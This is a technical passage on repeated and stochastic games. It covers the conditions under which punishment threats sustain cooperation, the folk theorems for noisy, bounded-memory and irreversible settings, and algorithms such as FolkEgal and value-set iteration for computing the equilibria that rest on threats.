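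If the reward for defecting against a cooperator rises from 4 to 5.5, the gain from cheating becomes 2.5. One round of punishment takes less than 2 from the cheater, however patient it is, so it never deters cheating. Two rounds are enough if γ is at least about 0.72.

| Length of punishment | Lowest γ, temptation of 4 | Lowest γ, temptation of 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 0.50 | None |
| Two rounds | 0.37 | 0.72 |
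| Three rounds | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| For ever | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) stress in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that when players discount the future, lengthening a punishment cannot make it arbitrarily severe, because later rounds count for less and less.

A cheater may also do better by cheating repeatedly. Against tit-for-tat, a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5.5 and then 0. Constant cooperation earns at least as much only if γ is at least 5/6, well above the 5/9 that grim trigger needs. Garrido-Merchán finds a similar gap in a dilemma with a temptation of 5, where the thresholds are 2/3 for tit-for-tat and 1/2 for grim trigger, and concludes that designers of learning agents should choose the discount factor and the memory together.

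### When the punisher has to get into position

In a repeated game, punishment can start in the next round. In a Markov game, the punisher may first have to reach a state in which it can do harm, as a patrol boat must first sail to the fishing ground. If a permanent punishment begins d steps after the offence, the condition becomes

g ≤ ℓ γᵈ/(1 − γ).

With a gain of 2.5, a loss of 2 per step and γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2.70 for a delay of 19 steps and 2.43 for a delay of 20. The threat therefore works only if the punishment starts within 19 steps. This assumes that the cheater gains only once. If it gains 2.5 at every step until the punishment starts, the punishment must start within 5 steps.

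Cheating can also move the game to a different state, which changes what both players can do next. Suppose the plan calls for joint action a in state s, and player i considers a deviation that would change the joint action to a′. Let V_i be the player's values under the plan and W_i its values under the punishment. The deviation does not pay if

r_i(s, a′) − r_i(s, a) ≤ γ [Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_i(s′) − Σ P(s′ | s, a′) W_i(s′)].

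Because the two sums use different transition probabilities, a deviation that leads to a favourable state can benefit the player even if it brings no immediate gain. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, notes that players in stochastic games have a much richer set of possible deviations than players in repeated games.

### Threats that a player would carry out

The inequality assumes that the punishment will happen. With tit-for-tat in the running dilemma, it often would not. Suppose γ is 0.9 and player 2 has just defected against a cooperating player 1. If both players now follow tit-for-tat, they take turns defecting, and player 1 gets 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, worth about 21. If player 1 cooperates instead, player 2 copies player 1's earlier cooperation and both then cooperate forever, which is worth 30 to player 1. Tit-for-tat by both players is a Nash equilibrium, but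 it is not subgame-perfect, because player 1 would rather forgive than punish.

Grim trigger does not have this problem, because mutual defection is an equilibrium. James Friedman used the same idea in 1971 for repeated games in general. If a plan gives every player more than some equilibrium of the one-shot game, sufficiently patient players can sustain it by threatening to switch permanently to that equilibrium after any deviation. In a Markov game, the players can switch to a Markov perfect equilibrium, which exists by Fink and Takahashi's theorem. The threat is credible because a Markov perfect equilibrium is also subgame-perfect.

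But the threat of reverting to the stationary equilibrium may be too weak to deter cheating. In the keep-or-send game, player 2 got the same payoff under this threat whether it cheated or not. Harsher punishments often hurt the punisher as well, and Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which the punisher suffers more than the offender. The actions here are called "mild" and "harsh".

| | Player 2 is mild | Player 2 is harsh |
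|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 is mild** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **Player 1 is harsh** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each player can guarantee itself 0 by being mild. Suppose the players want to average 0.5 each by following a shared random signal, under which both are mild with probability 3/4 and both are harsh with probability 1/4. When the signal is "harsh", a player gains 1 by being mild instead. If γ is 0.9, player 2 must hold player 1 to 0 for three rounds to cancel this gain. Player 1's best reply is to be mild, so player 2 gets −2 in each of those rounds. Returning to the plan afterwards is worth 5, so punishing is worth about −1.8 to player 2 after discounting. If player 2 refuses to punish, it gets 1 immediately and can guarantee itself at least 0 in every later round, so no further threat can persuade it to punish.

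Fudenberg and Maskin solve the problem by making the offender take part in the punishment. After any deviation, both players are harsh for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the plan, and any further deviation restarts the punishment. Here one round is enough. Carrying it out is worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 to each player. A player who is mild during that round gets 0 and then faces the punishment again, for a total of 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15. The same comparison deters the original offence.

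With three or more players, there may be no joint action that punishes everyone at once. The usual solution is to reward the punishers afterward by moving to a plan that gives each of them slightly more than it would have received as the offender. A punisher that shirks becomes the next target and loses this bonus.

Such rewards are not always possible. In another of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, three players each choose one of two actions, and all get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions. But however the three players randomize, at least two of them choose the same action with probability at least 1/2 each, so the remaining player can match them with probability at least 1/4. Since everyone always receives the same payoff, any reward for the punishers also rewards the offender. No subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players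 an average payoff below 1/4, even though each player's security value is 0.

### What patient players can sustain

The folk theorems describe which payoffs threats of this kind can sustain. They use average payoffs, which are discounted totals multiplied by 1 − γ, so permanent cooperation in the running dilemma averages 3 for every γ. A set of payoffs, one per player, is feasible if it is a weighted average of the entries in the reward table.

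Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem concerns repeated games in which every player sees all past actions. It applies to any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. If the players are patient enough, some subgame-perfect equilibrium has exactly these average payoffs. The theorem requires either that there are two players or that the set of such payoffs has "full dimension", meaning that any player's payoff can change slightly without changing the others'. It also assumes that the players share a random signal. Without one, equilibrium payoffs can still come as close to the chosen payoffs as desired.

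With two players, the lowest payoff that one can hold the other to equals the other's security value. With more players, this payoff can be higher than the security value, because the punishers randomise independently and may be unable to coordinate fully. The punishers may also need to randomise when others can see only the actions they choose, not the probabilities they use. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this problem by adjusting later rewards so that a punisher is indifferent between the actions it should mix.

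The theorem allows very unequal outcomes. In the running dilemma, a shared signal could tell player 1 to defect and player 2 to cooperate in 60 per cent of rounds, and both to cooperate in the rest. Their average rewards are then 3.6 and 1.2. Player 2 accepts this because permanent defection would give it only 1. Defecting always raises a player's reward in that round by exactly 1, so player 2 obeys if 1 ≤ 0.2γ/(1 − γ), which requires γ to be at least 5/6. In general, a plan of this kind that gives a player an average of 1 + x requires γ to be at least 1/(1 + x). Equal cooperation, where x is 2, has the lowest threshold, 1/3. When γ is below that, permanent defection is the only equilibrium.

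As the discount factor approaches one, Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria support the same payoffs in the limit, so requiring threats to be credible rules out none of them. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, give conditions under which the payoffs are already the same above a computable discount factor.

### Games in which a move can be irreversible

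Dutta extended the folk theorem to stochastic games in which the players see all past actions. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014) lists three assumptions behind this result: the set of feasible long-run payoffs does not depend on the starting state, that set has full dimension, and the lowest long-run payoff to which the others can hold a player does not depend on the starting state.

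These assumptions make the delay before a punishment unimportant for patient players. If the players can always return to any state, the expected time to reach it is bounded, while the total weight of the future, γ/(1 − γ), grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, assume irreducibility, which means that no single player can prevent the game from reaching any given state. The two state-independence assumptions then hold.

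The keep-or-send game is not irreducible. Player 1 can keep it in state 1 forever, where player 2 earns nothing, but from state 2, player 2 can guarantee itself 1 per step by keeping. Player 2's long-run security value is therefore 0 or 1 depending on where the game starts, so Dutta's theorem does not apply. Threats can still work, as they did in the previous section's plans, but not every payoff above the players' security values is guaranteed to be attainable. If every move had a small chance of leading to the wrong state, neither player could hold the game in one state, and this difficulty would disappear.

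In the extreme case, the first move decides everything. Fudenberg and Yamamoto note that any one-shot game can be written as a stochastic game with two states, in which play moves after one step to a state that nobody can leave. If the one-shot game is the prisoner's dilemma, the players defect whatever the value of γ, because no later choice can affect anyone's payoff. Irreversibility can also help cooperation, as in Gan and Majumdar's game, where any defection ends the game. Because its effect depends on the details of the game, irreversibility rules out a general theorem.

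States that change slowly cause similar trouble. *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes* (Pęski and Wiseman, 2015) studies games in which players act more and more often, while breakthroughs or market shocks remain as rare in calendar time as before. The discount factor per step approaches 1, but the players do not become more patient about the next change of state. If the state changes at the same rate as the players discount the future, about half of the discounted total comes before the first change, however short the steps are. The attainable payoffs therefore usually depend on the starting state. Pęski and Wiseman prove a folk theorem for this case, but they have to redefine which payoffs are feasible and acceptable to the players. Their definition covers games in which the first firm to make a breakthrough captures the market permanently.

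### Noise and false alarms

If players see each other's actions perfectly, a severe threat does not lower their payoffs, because nobody ever has to carry it out. With noise, however, players may carry out the punishment by mistake. Suppose the players in the running dilemma see only a public report of each round, which wrongly shows a defection in 1 per cent of the rounds in which both cooperated. Grim trigger then leads to permanent defection after 100 rounds on average, although nobody has cheated. The table compares grim trigger's average payoff with that of a rule under which both players defect once after a bad report and then start again.

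| γ | Grim trigger | One round of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| 0.99 | 2.01 | 2.98 |
| 0.999 | 1.18 | 2.98 |

Patience makes grim trigger a stronger deterrent, but it also gives more weight to the long punishment that follows the first false alarm. The one-round punishment reduces payoffs only slightly, but with a temptation payoff of 5.5 it would no longer deter cheating, so the players would have to accept longer punishments and larger losses.

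The players can waste less if the report shows who probably cheated. Mutual defection hurts both of them, while moving some future payoff from the suspect to the other player reduces their total payoff by less. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin used this idea to prove a folk theorem for noisy repeated games in 1994. Fudenberg and Yamamoto later extended the theorem to stochastic games, as did Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2009). Both papers appeared in journals in 2011.

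In these theorems, everyone sees the state and a noisy public signal, and strategies depend only on this public information. The theorems make two main demands on the information:

- **Detecting a deviation.** Each action of a player must change the probabilities of what everyone sees in a way that no mixture of its other actions can imitate.
- **Identifying the deviator.** For each pair of players, there must be some joint strategy from which a deviation by one looks statistically different from a deviation by the other.

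Hörner and colleagues allow players to draw conclusions from the next state as well as from the signal, so their conditions are weaker than Fudenberg and Yamamoto's. They illustrate this with a game similar to the keep-or-send game, in which neither player sees the other's choices and there is no signal. Each player has its own state, where it chooses between a selfish action, which gives both players 1, and a generous one, which gives itself nothing and the other player 3. If both actions leave the state unchanged with the same probability, the players learn nothing about each other's choices and can earn only 1 each. If the generous action leaves the state unchanged 90 per cent of the time and the selfish one only 10 per cent, a quick change of state is evidence of selfishness, and patient players can average up to 1.5 each.

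Fudenberg and Yamamoto's proof combines stationary strategies with memory. The players ignore the signals and respond only to the state until the game returns to the state where it began. They then use the signals they saw along the way to choose a new plan that rewards or punishes what they did. In *Stochastic games with hidden states* (2019), Yamamoto later proved a folk theorem for games in which the players see the actions but receive only noisy information about the state.

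### Deciding when the evidence is strong enough

These proofs show that suitable equilibria exist but give players little guidance on when to punish. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) propose that players use a statistical test to decide. They study repeated games in which players agree to randomise and can see each other's actions but not the probabilities behind them. If a player is supposed to send with probability 2/3, a single keep does not prove that the player has deviated, but ten in a row would be strong evidence, since a player following the plan would keep ten times in a row with a probability of only 1 in 59,049. Capitaine and colleagues compare this to anti-doping rules, under which officials act when an athlete's blood values over time become too unlikely to be natural.

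In their general scheme, the players cooperate until the test rejects the hypothesis that everyone is following the plan, and then punish for ever. They offer two versions:

| | Continuous test | Test after each block of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ever punishing an innocent player | Below a limit set in advance | No overall limit |
| Deviations it deters | Switching to other fixed probabilities | Any, including well-timed cheating |
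| Type of equilibrium | Nash | Subgame-perfect |

Both versions use relaxed definitions of equilibrium that let players ignore very unlikely histories. The missing limit in the second version matters because small risks add up. If each block had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, there would be about a 50 per cent chance that innocent players had begun punishing each other after 69 blocks.

### Threats with a short memory

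The folk theorems discussed so far assume that players remember every past round. Remembering one round is enough to sustain mutual cooperation in the dilemma, but other plans are harder to enforce. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2011), in *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem*, consider players who take turns defecting. In the dilemma used here, each player would alternately get 4 and 0. Suppose the players remember only the last M rounds, and they continue the rotation if those rounds fit it and defect otherwise.

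The rule fails when only the oldest remembered round contains an error. Both players are then supposed to defect. Suppose the rotation would instead have player 1 cooperate and player 2 defect. If player 1 cooperates, the new round fits the rotation, the error drops out of memory, and the rotation resumes. Player 1 gets 0 instead of 1 now, but then alternates between 4 and 0 instead of getting 1 every round, so it prefers to break the punishment if γ is above 1/3. One could change the rule to resume the rotation after this history, but a player could then exploit the history one round earlier in the same way. Repeating the change eventually produces a rule that never punishes.

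Barlo and colleagues solve this with "signal sequences", which they compare to rituals. In the dilemma, the plan regularly includes at least two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation followed by mutual defection. Players who have just seen this ritual know that the plan is in force and can ignore what came before. Nobody can fake the ritual to escape punishment, because the punishment is mutual defection and a single player cannot turn that into mutual cooperation. When the players remember nothing but mutual defection, they start the plan again. The ritual lowers average payoffs, but only slightly if the cycle is long enough.

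For any desired precision, the resulting theorem gives one memory length M with which players can approximate every target payoff at all high enough discount factors. The theorem holds for two players if some feasible payoffs give both more than their punishment levels, and for more players if the payoffs have full dimension. These punishment levels assume that the punishers do not randomise. The published version, *Bounded memory Folk Theorem*, extends the result to the lower levels that randomised punishments can reach.

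The number of actions also matters. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009), in *Repeated games with one-memory*, show that one round of memory is enough when players have a rich range of actions, such as continuous prices, because they can encode the whole history in tiny variations of the latest action. With only a few actions, one round may be too little to sustain any efficient outcome. Noise makes short memory more limiting. Barlo and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Cole and Kocherlakota for a noisy prisoner's dilemma. For some parameters, permanent defection is the only equilibrium if both players have finite memories and must respond to the public record in the same way, although unlimited memory would allow other equilibria.

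### A theory that allows almost everything

The folk theorems allow a wide range of payoffs, which is also the main objection to them. In the dilemma used as the running example, the allowed payoffs cover two thirds of the feasible set by area. Garrido-Merchán concludes that we learn almost nothing from a report that two learners "reached an equilibrium" of a repeated dilemma.

According to Rasmusen (1992), equilibrium theory puts almost no restriction on what an observer can see over a finite stretch of play. In the prisoner's dilemma used as the running example, the players can follow any sequence of joint actions for the first 20 rounds and then cooperate forever, provided that they defect forever if anyone departs from the sequence. In the worst case, a player gets nothing for 20 rounds and then 3 per round, a discounted average of 3γ²⁰. If γ is at least 0.95, this is more than the 1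 it could get by refusing to follow the sequence, so any opening of 20 rounds is consistent with equilibrium.

In a long game with a known end, threats between fully rational players can unravel, which can narrow the range of equilibrium payoffs. Fudenberg and Maskin show that this depends on the players being certain of each other's rationality. If there is any chance, however small, that a player is "crazy" and follows some fixed rule, then a suitable choice of rule can approximate any payoffs that the folk theorem allows for two players. A modeller who assumes a particular kind of irrationality gets a sharper prediction, but the prediction depends on that assumption.

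The theory still rules out payoffs below a player's security value. It also rules out any plan that violates the punishment inequality because players are too impatient, the temptation is too large, or the punishment comes too late. It does not determine which of the remaining equilibria players will reach, so predicting that requires an account of how they choose or learn.

Learning does not necessarily narrow the range of sustainable payoffs either. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, study independent Q-learners that remember a fixed number of rounds. They build on Barlo and colleagues' theorem, using equilibria in which every deviation causes a strict loss. If the learners' Q-tables start close enough to the Q-values of such an equilibrium and the learning rate is small enough, the learners keep playing it with high probability.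 They can therefore sustain nearly any payoffs above the levels to which punishers can hold them without randomising. The result does not cover where learners end up if their tables start far from every equilibrium.

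## Computing equilibria that rest on threats

The folk theorems prove that suitable threats exist, but players who want to use one must work out what to do while everyone complies and how to punish each possible offender. They must also check that the punishment outweighs the gain from cheating. One approach computes the cooperative plan and the punishments separately and then joins them. Another computes the set of all equilibrium payoffs from each state. Both are planning methods, like value iteration, and start from known rewards and transition probabilities.

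### Joining a plan to a punishment

*A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) gives an efficient algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player repeated game in which players maximize their average reward over infinitely many rounds. This is easier than finding one for a one-shot game because, by the folk theorem, any plan that gives both players more than their security values can be an equilibrium, and security values are easy to compute.

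*A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) extended the idea to Markov games. The players play the same Markov game repeatedly. Each round begins in the same state and continues after every step with probability γ. A player's payoff for a round is the sum of its rewards in that round, and each player tries to maximize its average payoff over all rounds. If a player deviates from the plan, punishment starts in the next round. A gain in one round doesn't affect an average over infinitely many rounds, so the punishment only has to leave the player with a lower average than the plan would.

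Many plans meet this condition. The algorithm, called FolkEgal, looks for the fairest one, which it defines using each player's advantage, the amount by which its payoff exceeds its security value. The fairest plan is the one that makes the smaller of the two advantages as large as possible. FolkEgal finds it as follows:

1. Solve two zero-sum games, one in which player 2 only tries to hurt player 1, and one with the roles reversed. The solutions give each player's security value, a defensive strategy that guarantees it, and an attack strategy that holds the other player down to its own security value.
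2. Treat the two players as a single decision-maker, and find the joint plan that is best for player 1 and the joint plan that is best for player 2. Each of these is an ordinary decision process.
3. If player 1 has the smaller advantage even in its own best plan, choose that plan, because no other can raise the smaller advantage. Do the same for player 2. Otherwise, search for a fairer plan between the two.
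4. If the smaller advantage in the chosen plan is no more than the permitted error, have both players use their defensive strategies. Otherwise they follow the plan, and anyone who departs from it faces the attack strategy.

In the keep-or-send game with γ = 3/4, FolkEgal needs no search. Suppose each round starts in state 1. Player 1 can secure 4 by always keeping, and player 2 can hold player 1 to 4 by always sending the game back. Player 2's security value is 0, because player 1 can keep the game in state 1. In player 1's best plan, player 1 sends and player 2 then keeps, which gives them 9 and 6. Their advantages over their security values are 5 and 6. Player 1's is smaller, so the algorithm stops.

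This is the cooperative plan from the earlier section with a different punishment. Player 2 can raise its payoff for a round from 6 to at most 6.86 by sending the game back, but player 1 then keeps in every later round and player 2 gets nothing. The threat deters player 2, but player 1 would get only 4 per round while carrying it out. FolkEgal guarantees a Nash equilibrium, which need not be subgame-perfect.

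When a search is necessary, the algorithm starts from two plans, one that favours player 2, with payoffs L, and one that favours player 1, with payoffs R. It picks weights that give L and R the same weighted sum, then solves the decision process whose reward is the sum of the two players' rewards under those weights. If some plan scores higher than L and R, its payoffs replace L if it favours player 2 or R if it favours player 1, and the search repeats. Otherwise, the players can reach the fairest point by alternating between the plans for L and R in the right proportions.

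In the running prisoner's dilemma with one-step rounds, each player's security value is 1, so the advantages are (−1, 3) at L, where only player 2 defects, and (3, −1) at R. With equal weights, L and R each score 1. Mutual cooperation, with advantages of (2, 2), scores 2 and replaces R. The next pass finds nothing better, so the algorithm returns mutual cooperation.

The search is fast because the triangle that could still contain a fairer point loses at least half its area with each pass. When the area is ν, the best point found so far is within √(2ν) of the optimum. If the initial area is 10,000, the error falls below 0.1 within 21 passes. Solving the decision processes and zero-sum games also takes polynomial time for a given discount factor and accuracy. By contrast, applying Littman and Stone's algorithm to a payoff table of all deterministic stationary strategies would require a table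 that grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Five grid games

Munoz de Cote and Littman compared FolkEgal with three kinds of value iteration on small grids. Two players move simultaneously, and a coin toss decides who gets a square that both try to enter. Reaching a goal gives a reward of 100 and ends the round for both, so a player scores only if it arrives first or at the same time as the other. Each move has a reward of −1, or −10 in the asymmetric game, and standing still has a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.95. The table gives both players' payoffs, or a single number if they are equal.

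| Game | Foe rule | Friend rule | Correlated equilibrium | FolkEgal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0 | 45.7 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| Chicken | 43.7 | 42.7 | 88.3, 43.7 | 83.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 46.5 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 88.8 |
| Compromise | 0 | −20.0 | 68.2, 70.1 | 78.7 |
| Asymmetric | 0 | −200.0 | 32.1, 42.1 | 37.2 |

In the dilemma grid, both players can reach a shared goal in the centre in two steps, and each has a private goal three steps away. Both score if they go to their private goals, but only one gets in if both head for the centre. Each player still does better by heading for the centre whatever the other does, so under value iteration with correlated equilibria both go there and get 46.5 each.

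FolkEgal found a slightly better solution than the one Munoz de Cote and Littman expected, in which both players go to their private goals. In FolkEgal's solution, one player moves next to the shared goal and waits, without penalty, until the other is about to reach its private goal, so that they score together. The waiting player gets 89.3 and the other gets 88.3, and they swap roles each round. The waiting player could enter the shared goal a step early and earn about 94 for that round. If the other player then raced for the centre in every later round, the cheater would average 46.5.

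In Chicken, FolkEgal also has one player wait for the other. Both players want the middle path, as in Hu and Wellman's shared-goal grid. The one who takes it stops beside the goal until the other catches up. This gives each player 83.6, while the correlated equilibrium gives one of them 88.3 and the other 43.7. To reach the fairest point in the asymmetric game, the players must use a plan worth (32.13, 42.13) in about nine rounds out of ten and one worth (85, −10) in the rest, for an average of 37.2 each.

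Value iteration with correlated equilibria did better than its designers' theory guarantees. It reached a Nash equilibrium in all five games, and Munoz de Cote and Littman, who had designed some of them to defeat it, were surprised by how robust it was. In the compromise game, where neither player can reach its goal unless the other steps aside, it even found a way for the players to establish trust through their positions on the board. Player A stands in player B's goal while B walks past to a far corner. B waits there until A has stepped back, and then both are three steps from their goals and arrive together. Still, the algorithm found the fairest outcome only in the coordination game. Results from five hand-built grids also give little evidence of how often it fails, and Zinkevich and colleagues had already found random games in which it never converges.

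### A set of values for every state

FolkEgal can ignore the size of the gain from cheating because rounds repeat forever and only averages count. In a single discounted game, a gain today may outweigh all later punishment. So whether a plan is safe depends on what the players can promise and threaten from the next state onwards, which in turn depends on the states after that.

Murray and Gordon, in *Multi-Robot Negotiation*, dealt with this by storing a value set V(s) for each state s, in place of the single payoff vector that ordinary value iteration stores. A vector belongs to the set if some equilibrium starting in s gives the players exactly those payoffs. Economists had used similar sets for repeated games. Murray and Gordon's algorithm begins with sets that are too large and repeats three steps, known together as a backup:

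1. For each joint action a, take every way of choosing one vector from the value set of each possible next state. Average the vectors using the transition probabilities, multiply by γ and add the rewards for a.
2. Delete any result that gives a player less than it could get by deviating once and then being punished.
3. Pool the remaining vectors for all joint actions, and add every weighted average of them, because the players can use a public random signal to choose.

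For player i, the threshold in the second step is the largest value, over all its possible deviations, of

r_i(s, a′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a′) V_i^pun(s′),

where a′ is the joint action after the deviation and V_i^pun(s′) is i's payoff from s′ in an equilibrium that is bad for i. The players need to know such equilibria before they start. Because the punishments are themselves equilibria, the threats are credible.

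In *Solving Stochastic Games*, Mac Dermed and Isbell illustrate value sets with the Breakup Game, which Zinkevich and colleagues had used to show how long cyclic equilibria can be. The players take turns to either pass, which earns nothing, or exit, which ends the game. If player 1 exits, it gets 1 and player 2 gets −2. If player 2 exits, it gets −1 and player 1 gets 2. The discount factor γ is 0.9. No plan can have a player pass on its turn for less than it would get by exiting, which is 1 for player 1 and −1 for player 2.

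The sets converge to two triangles. Every equilibrium payoff is a weighted average of the corners for the current state.

| Whose turn | Corner (player 1, player 2) | How the players achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | (1, −2) | Player 1 exits |
| Player 1 | (1.8, −0.9) | Player 1 passes, then player 2 exits |
| Player 1 | (1, −0.5) | Player 1 always passes, and player 2 exits with probability 0.19 on each turn |
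| Player 2 | (2, −1) | Player 2 exits |
| Player 2 | (0.9, −0.45) | Player 2 passes, and the players then aim for (1, −0.5) |
| Player 2 | (0.9, −1) | Player 2 passes, and the players then aim for (1, −1.11) |

The players achieve (1, −0.5) by using a public signal. Player 1 will pass only if the next state is worth at least 1/0.9, or 1.11, to it. On player 2's turn, the signal selects the corner (2, −1) with probability 0.19 and (0.9, −0.45) otherwise, so player 1's average is 0.19 × 2 + 0.81 × 0.9 = 1.11, as required. Mac Dermed and Isbell print an exit probability of 0.55 for this plan, but that does not fit γ = 0.9.

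When the signal is to exit, player 2 would rather pass, because exiting is worth −1 and passing would be worth 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45 if nothing else changed. The plan prevents this by making the next target depend on whether player 2 obeyed. If the signal was to pass, the players aim for (1, −0.5) on player 1's turn. If the signal was to exit and player 2 passed anyway, they aim for (1, −2), which player 1 reaches by exiting at once. Disobeying is then worth 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8, less than the −1 from exiting. Player 1 gets 1 at both targets, so it loses nothing by punishing player 2.

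The game is in the same state after either kind of pass, and the deviation only selects a worse point in that state's set. The players therefore need to remember only the current target, not the whole history, because the target determines the next action and the new target after every possible outcome.

In the Breakup Game's only stationary equilibrium, each player exits with probability 0.19 on its own turn. Starting from player 1's turn, the payoffs are (1, −1.11), and both players would do better at the corner (1.8, −0.9).

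### Why the sets must start too large

Single-player value iteration reaches the right values from any starting point, but iteration on value sets may not. For the game that ends as soon as either player defects, Gan and Majumdar show that the result can depend on the starting point.

With a discount factor of 2/3, permanent cooperation in that game is worth 9 to each player. Suppose the iteration starts by assuming that future payoffs are worth 0. Cooperating with a cooperator then earns 3 and defecting against one earns 4, so both players defect and the set becomes the single point (1, 1). In the next pass, cooperation is worth 3 + 2/3 × 1 = 3.67, which is still less than 4. The set stays at (1, 1) forever, although cooperation is an equilibrium, because the pessimistic starting estimate leaves out the future payoffs that would have made cooperation worthwhile.

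The iteration can also start with every payoff up to 12, the most a player could earn by getting 4 forever. Cooperation then appears to be worth 3 + 2/3 × 12 = 11, which passes the test against 4. The next two updates give 10.33 and 9.89, and the estimate keeps falling towards the true value of 9.

Starting with payoffs that are too high is safe because later passes remove those that the players cannot achieve. In the Breakup Game, the initial sets might include the payoffs (2, 0), as if player 1 could collect its prize without player 2 ever exiting. No behaviour produces these payoffs, so each pass can only postpone them by another step and multiply them by 0.9. After six passes, player 1's payoff has fallen to 1.06. The seventh would lower it to 0.96, and the test removes it because player 1 can get 1 by exiting. Mac Dermed and Isbell report that the sets for this game had converged by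 the 50th pass.

Gan and Majumdar prove that this works in general. Their backup is monotone, meaning that larger input sets never produce smaller output sets. If the first sets contain every possible payoff, each pass produces sets that lie inside the previous ones and still contain every equilibrium payoff. In the limit, only the equilibrium payoffs remain. Alfred Tarski's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a monotone operation of this kind has a largest fixed point, and Gan and Majumdar show that this fixed point is the collection of true value sets.

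### From the first algorithm to a full proof

The exact backup is impractical because a value set can have a curved edge or more and more corners. Murray and Gordon stored only the farthest point of each set in each of a few chosen directions. They tested this on a simulated two-wheeled robot, with a different player controlling each wheel. The players had different lists of places to visit, and the game had about 25,000 states and nine joint actions. The players found a cooperative route when each set had four or more directions, but with two they could do no better than randomise between two selfish routes.

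Murray and Gordon also proposed a way for players to choose among equilibria. The players first take turns revealing equilibria they have computed, which the others can check. They then take turns proposing one. After every message, the talks have a small chance of ending, in which case everyone falls back on a poor equilibrium agreed in advance. Under certain conditions, rational players settle close to the Nash bargaining point, where the product of their gains over that fallback is largest. Negotiation replaces the "oracle" that Shoham and colleagues objected to, but the players still have to agree on the fallback and the rules of the talks.

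Mac Dermed and Isbell surrounded each set with straight boundaries in fixed directions, which can only make it larger. They did this because points taken from a set's edge describe a smaller set, and the next backup may then delete a valid plan that relies on a missing promise. They stopped when no set shrank by more than a chosen amount ε₁ in a pass, and argued that no player could then gain more than ε₁/(1 − γ) by deviating. With ε₁ = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 0.2.

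In tests on random games, the computing time grew only in proportion to the number of states. The number of joint actions was a tighter limit, since the method could handle only about 15, and no more than four players. In 2011, MacDermed, Narayan and colleagues made it about 240 times faster on games with ten states, two players and two actions per player, in *Quick Polytope Approximation of all Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games*. They use the same directions for every set, so they can store a set as a list of numbers for how far it extends in each direction. They can then average the sets of several next states by averaging the lists.

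In the game of Chicken from an earlier section, such a list allows payoffs that no correlated equilibrium gives. With eight directions, it limits each player's payoff to 7 and their average payoff to 5.25, among other limits. The point (7, 3.5) satisfies all eight limits, but the only correlated equilibrium that gives player 1 a payoff of 7 gives player 2 just 2. More directions would exclude this point but require more linear programs in each pass.

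Both later methods punish a deviation as harshly as possible, however much this lowers the punishers' own payoffs. MacDermed and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting equilibria may not be subgame-perfect, though they say the method is easy to extend.

Gan and Majumdar write that Murray and Gordon did not provide the approximations an algorithm needs to finish in finite time. The two later papers did, but Gan and Majumdar think these papers lack the formal analysis to support their main claims, so it is uncertain whether their results are correct and optimal. Mac Dermed and Isbell did check their algorithm against games with known solutions, but such tests cannot establish that it is correct in other games.

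Gan and Majumdar's own algorithm uses a mediator who privately recommends an action to each player at every step. The mediator may have a payoff of its own, such as the players' total, and looks for the correlated equilibrium that maximises it. Let π(a) be the probability that the mediator recommends joint action a. Let w(a, b, s′) be the target it sets if it recommended a, the players played b and the game moved to s′. A player i told to play a_i must not gain by playing something else:

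Σ π(a) [r_i(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w_i(a, a, s′)] ≥ Σ π(a) [r_i(s, a′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a′) w_i(a, a′, s′)].

The outer sums run over the joint actions a in which i's part is a_i, and a′ is the joint action after i's deviation. Every target w(a, b, s′) must belong to the value set of s′. Targets after a deviation come from the same sets as targets after obedience, so the punishments are always equilibria, and the algorithm finds them itself. Murray and Gordon's method needed the punishments as an input.

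To keep the sets manageable, Gan and Majumdar round them outwards to a grid. Every pass removes at least one grid point from some state's set, so the process must end. The result is within ε of the mediator's best exact equilibrium, and no player can gain more than δ by disobeying. For n players, the running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in

(1/(εδ(1 − γ)))ⁿ⁺¹.

The exponent makes the bound very large. With two players, γ = 0.9 and both errors set at a tenth of the range of possible payoffs, the grid spacing is 0.005 and the bound is about 8.2 million points per state. This is a worst case, and Mac Dermed and Isbell found that their similar algorithm took far less time than theory predicted.

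Permitting the disobedience δ weakens the result, but Gan and Majumdar prove that without it, even approximating the best equilibrium within a constant factor is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. They also construct a game in which both players must agree to enter a subgame that divides a fixed amount between them. The least that each will accept is irrational, and only one division satisfies both. If the mediator's probabilities must be rational, as on an ordinary computer, its payoff drops from the highest possible value to the lowest.

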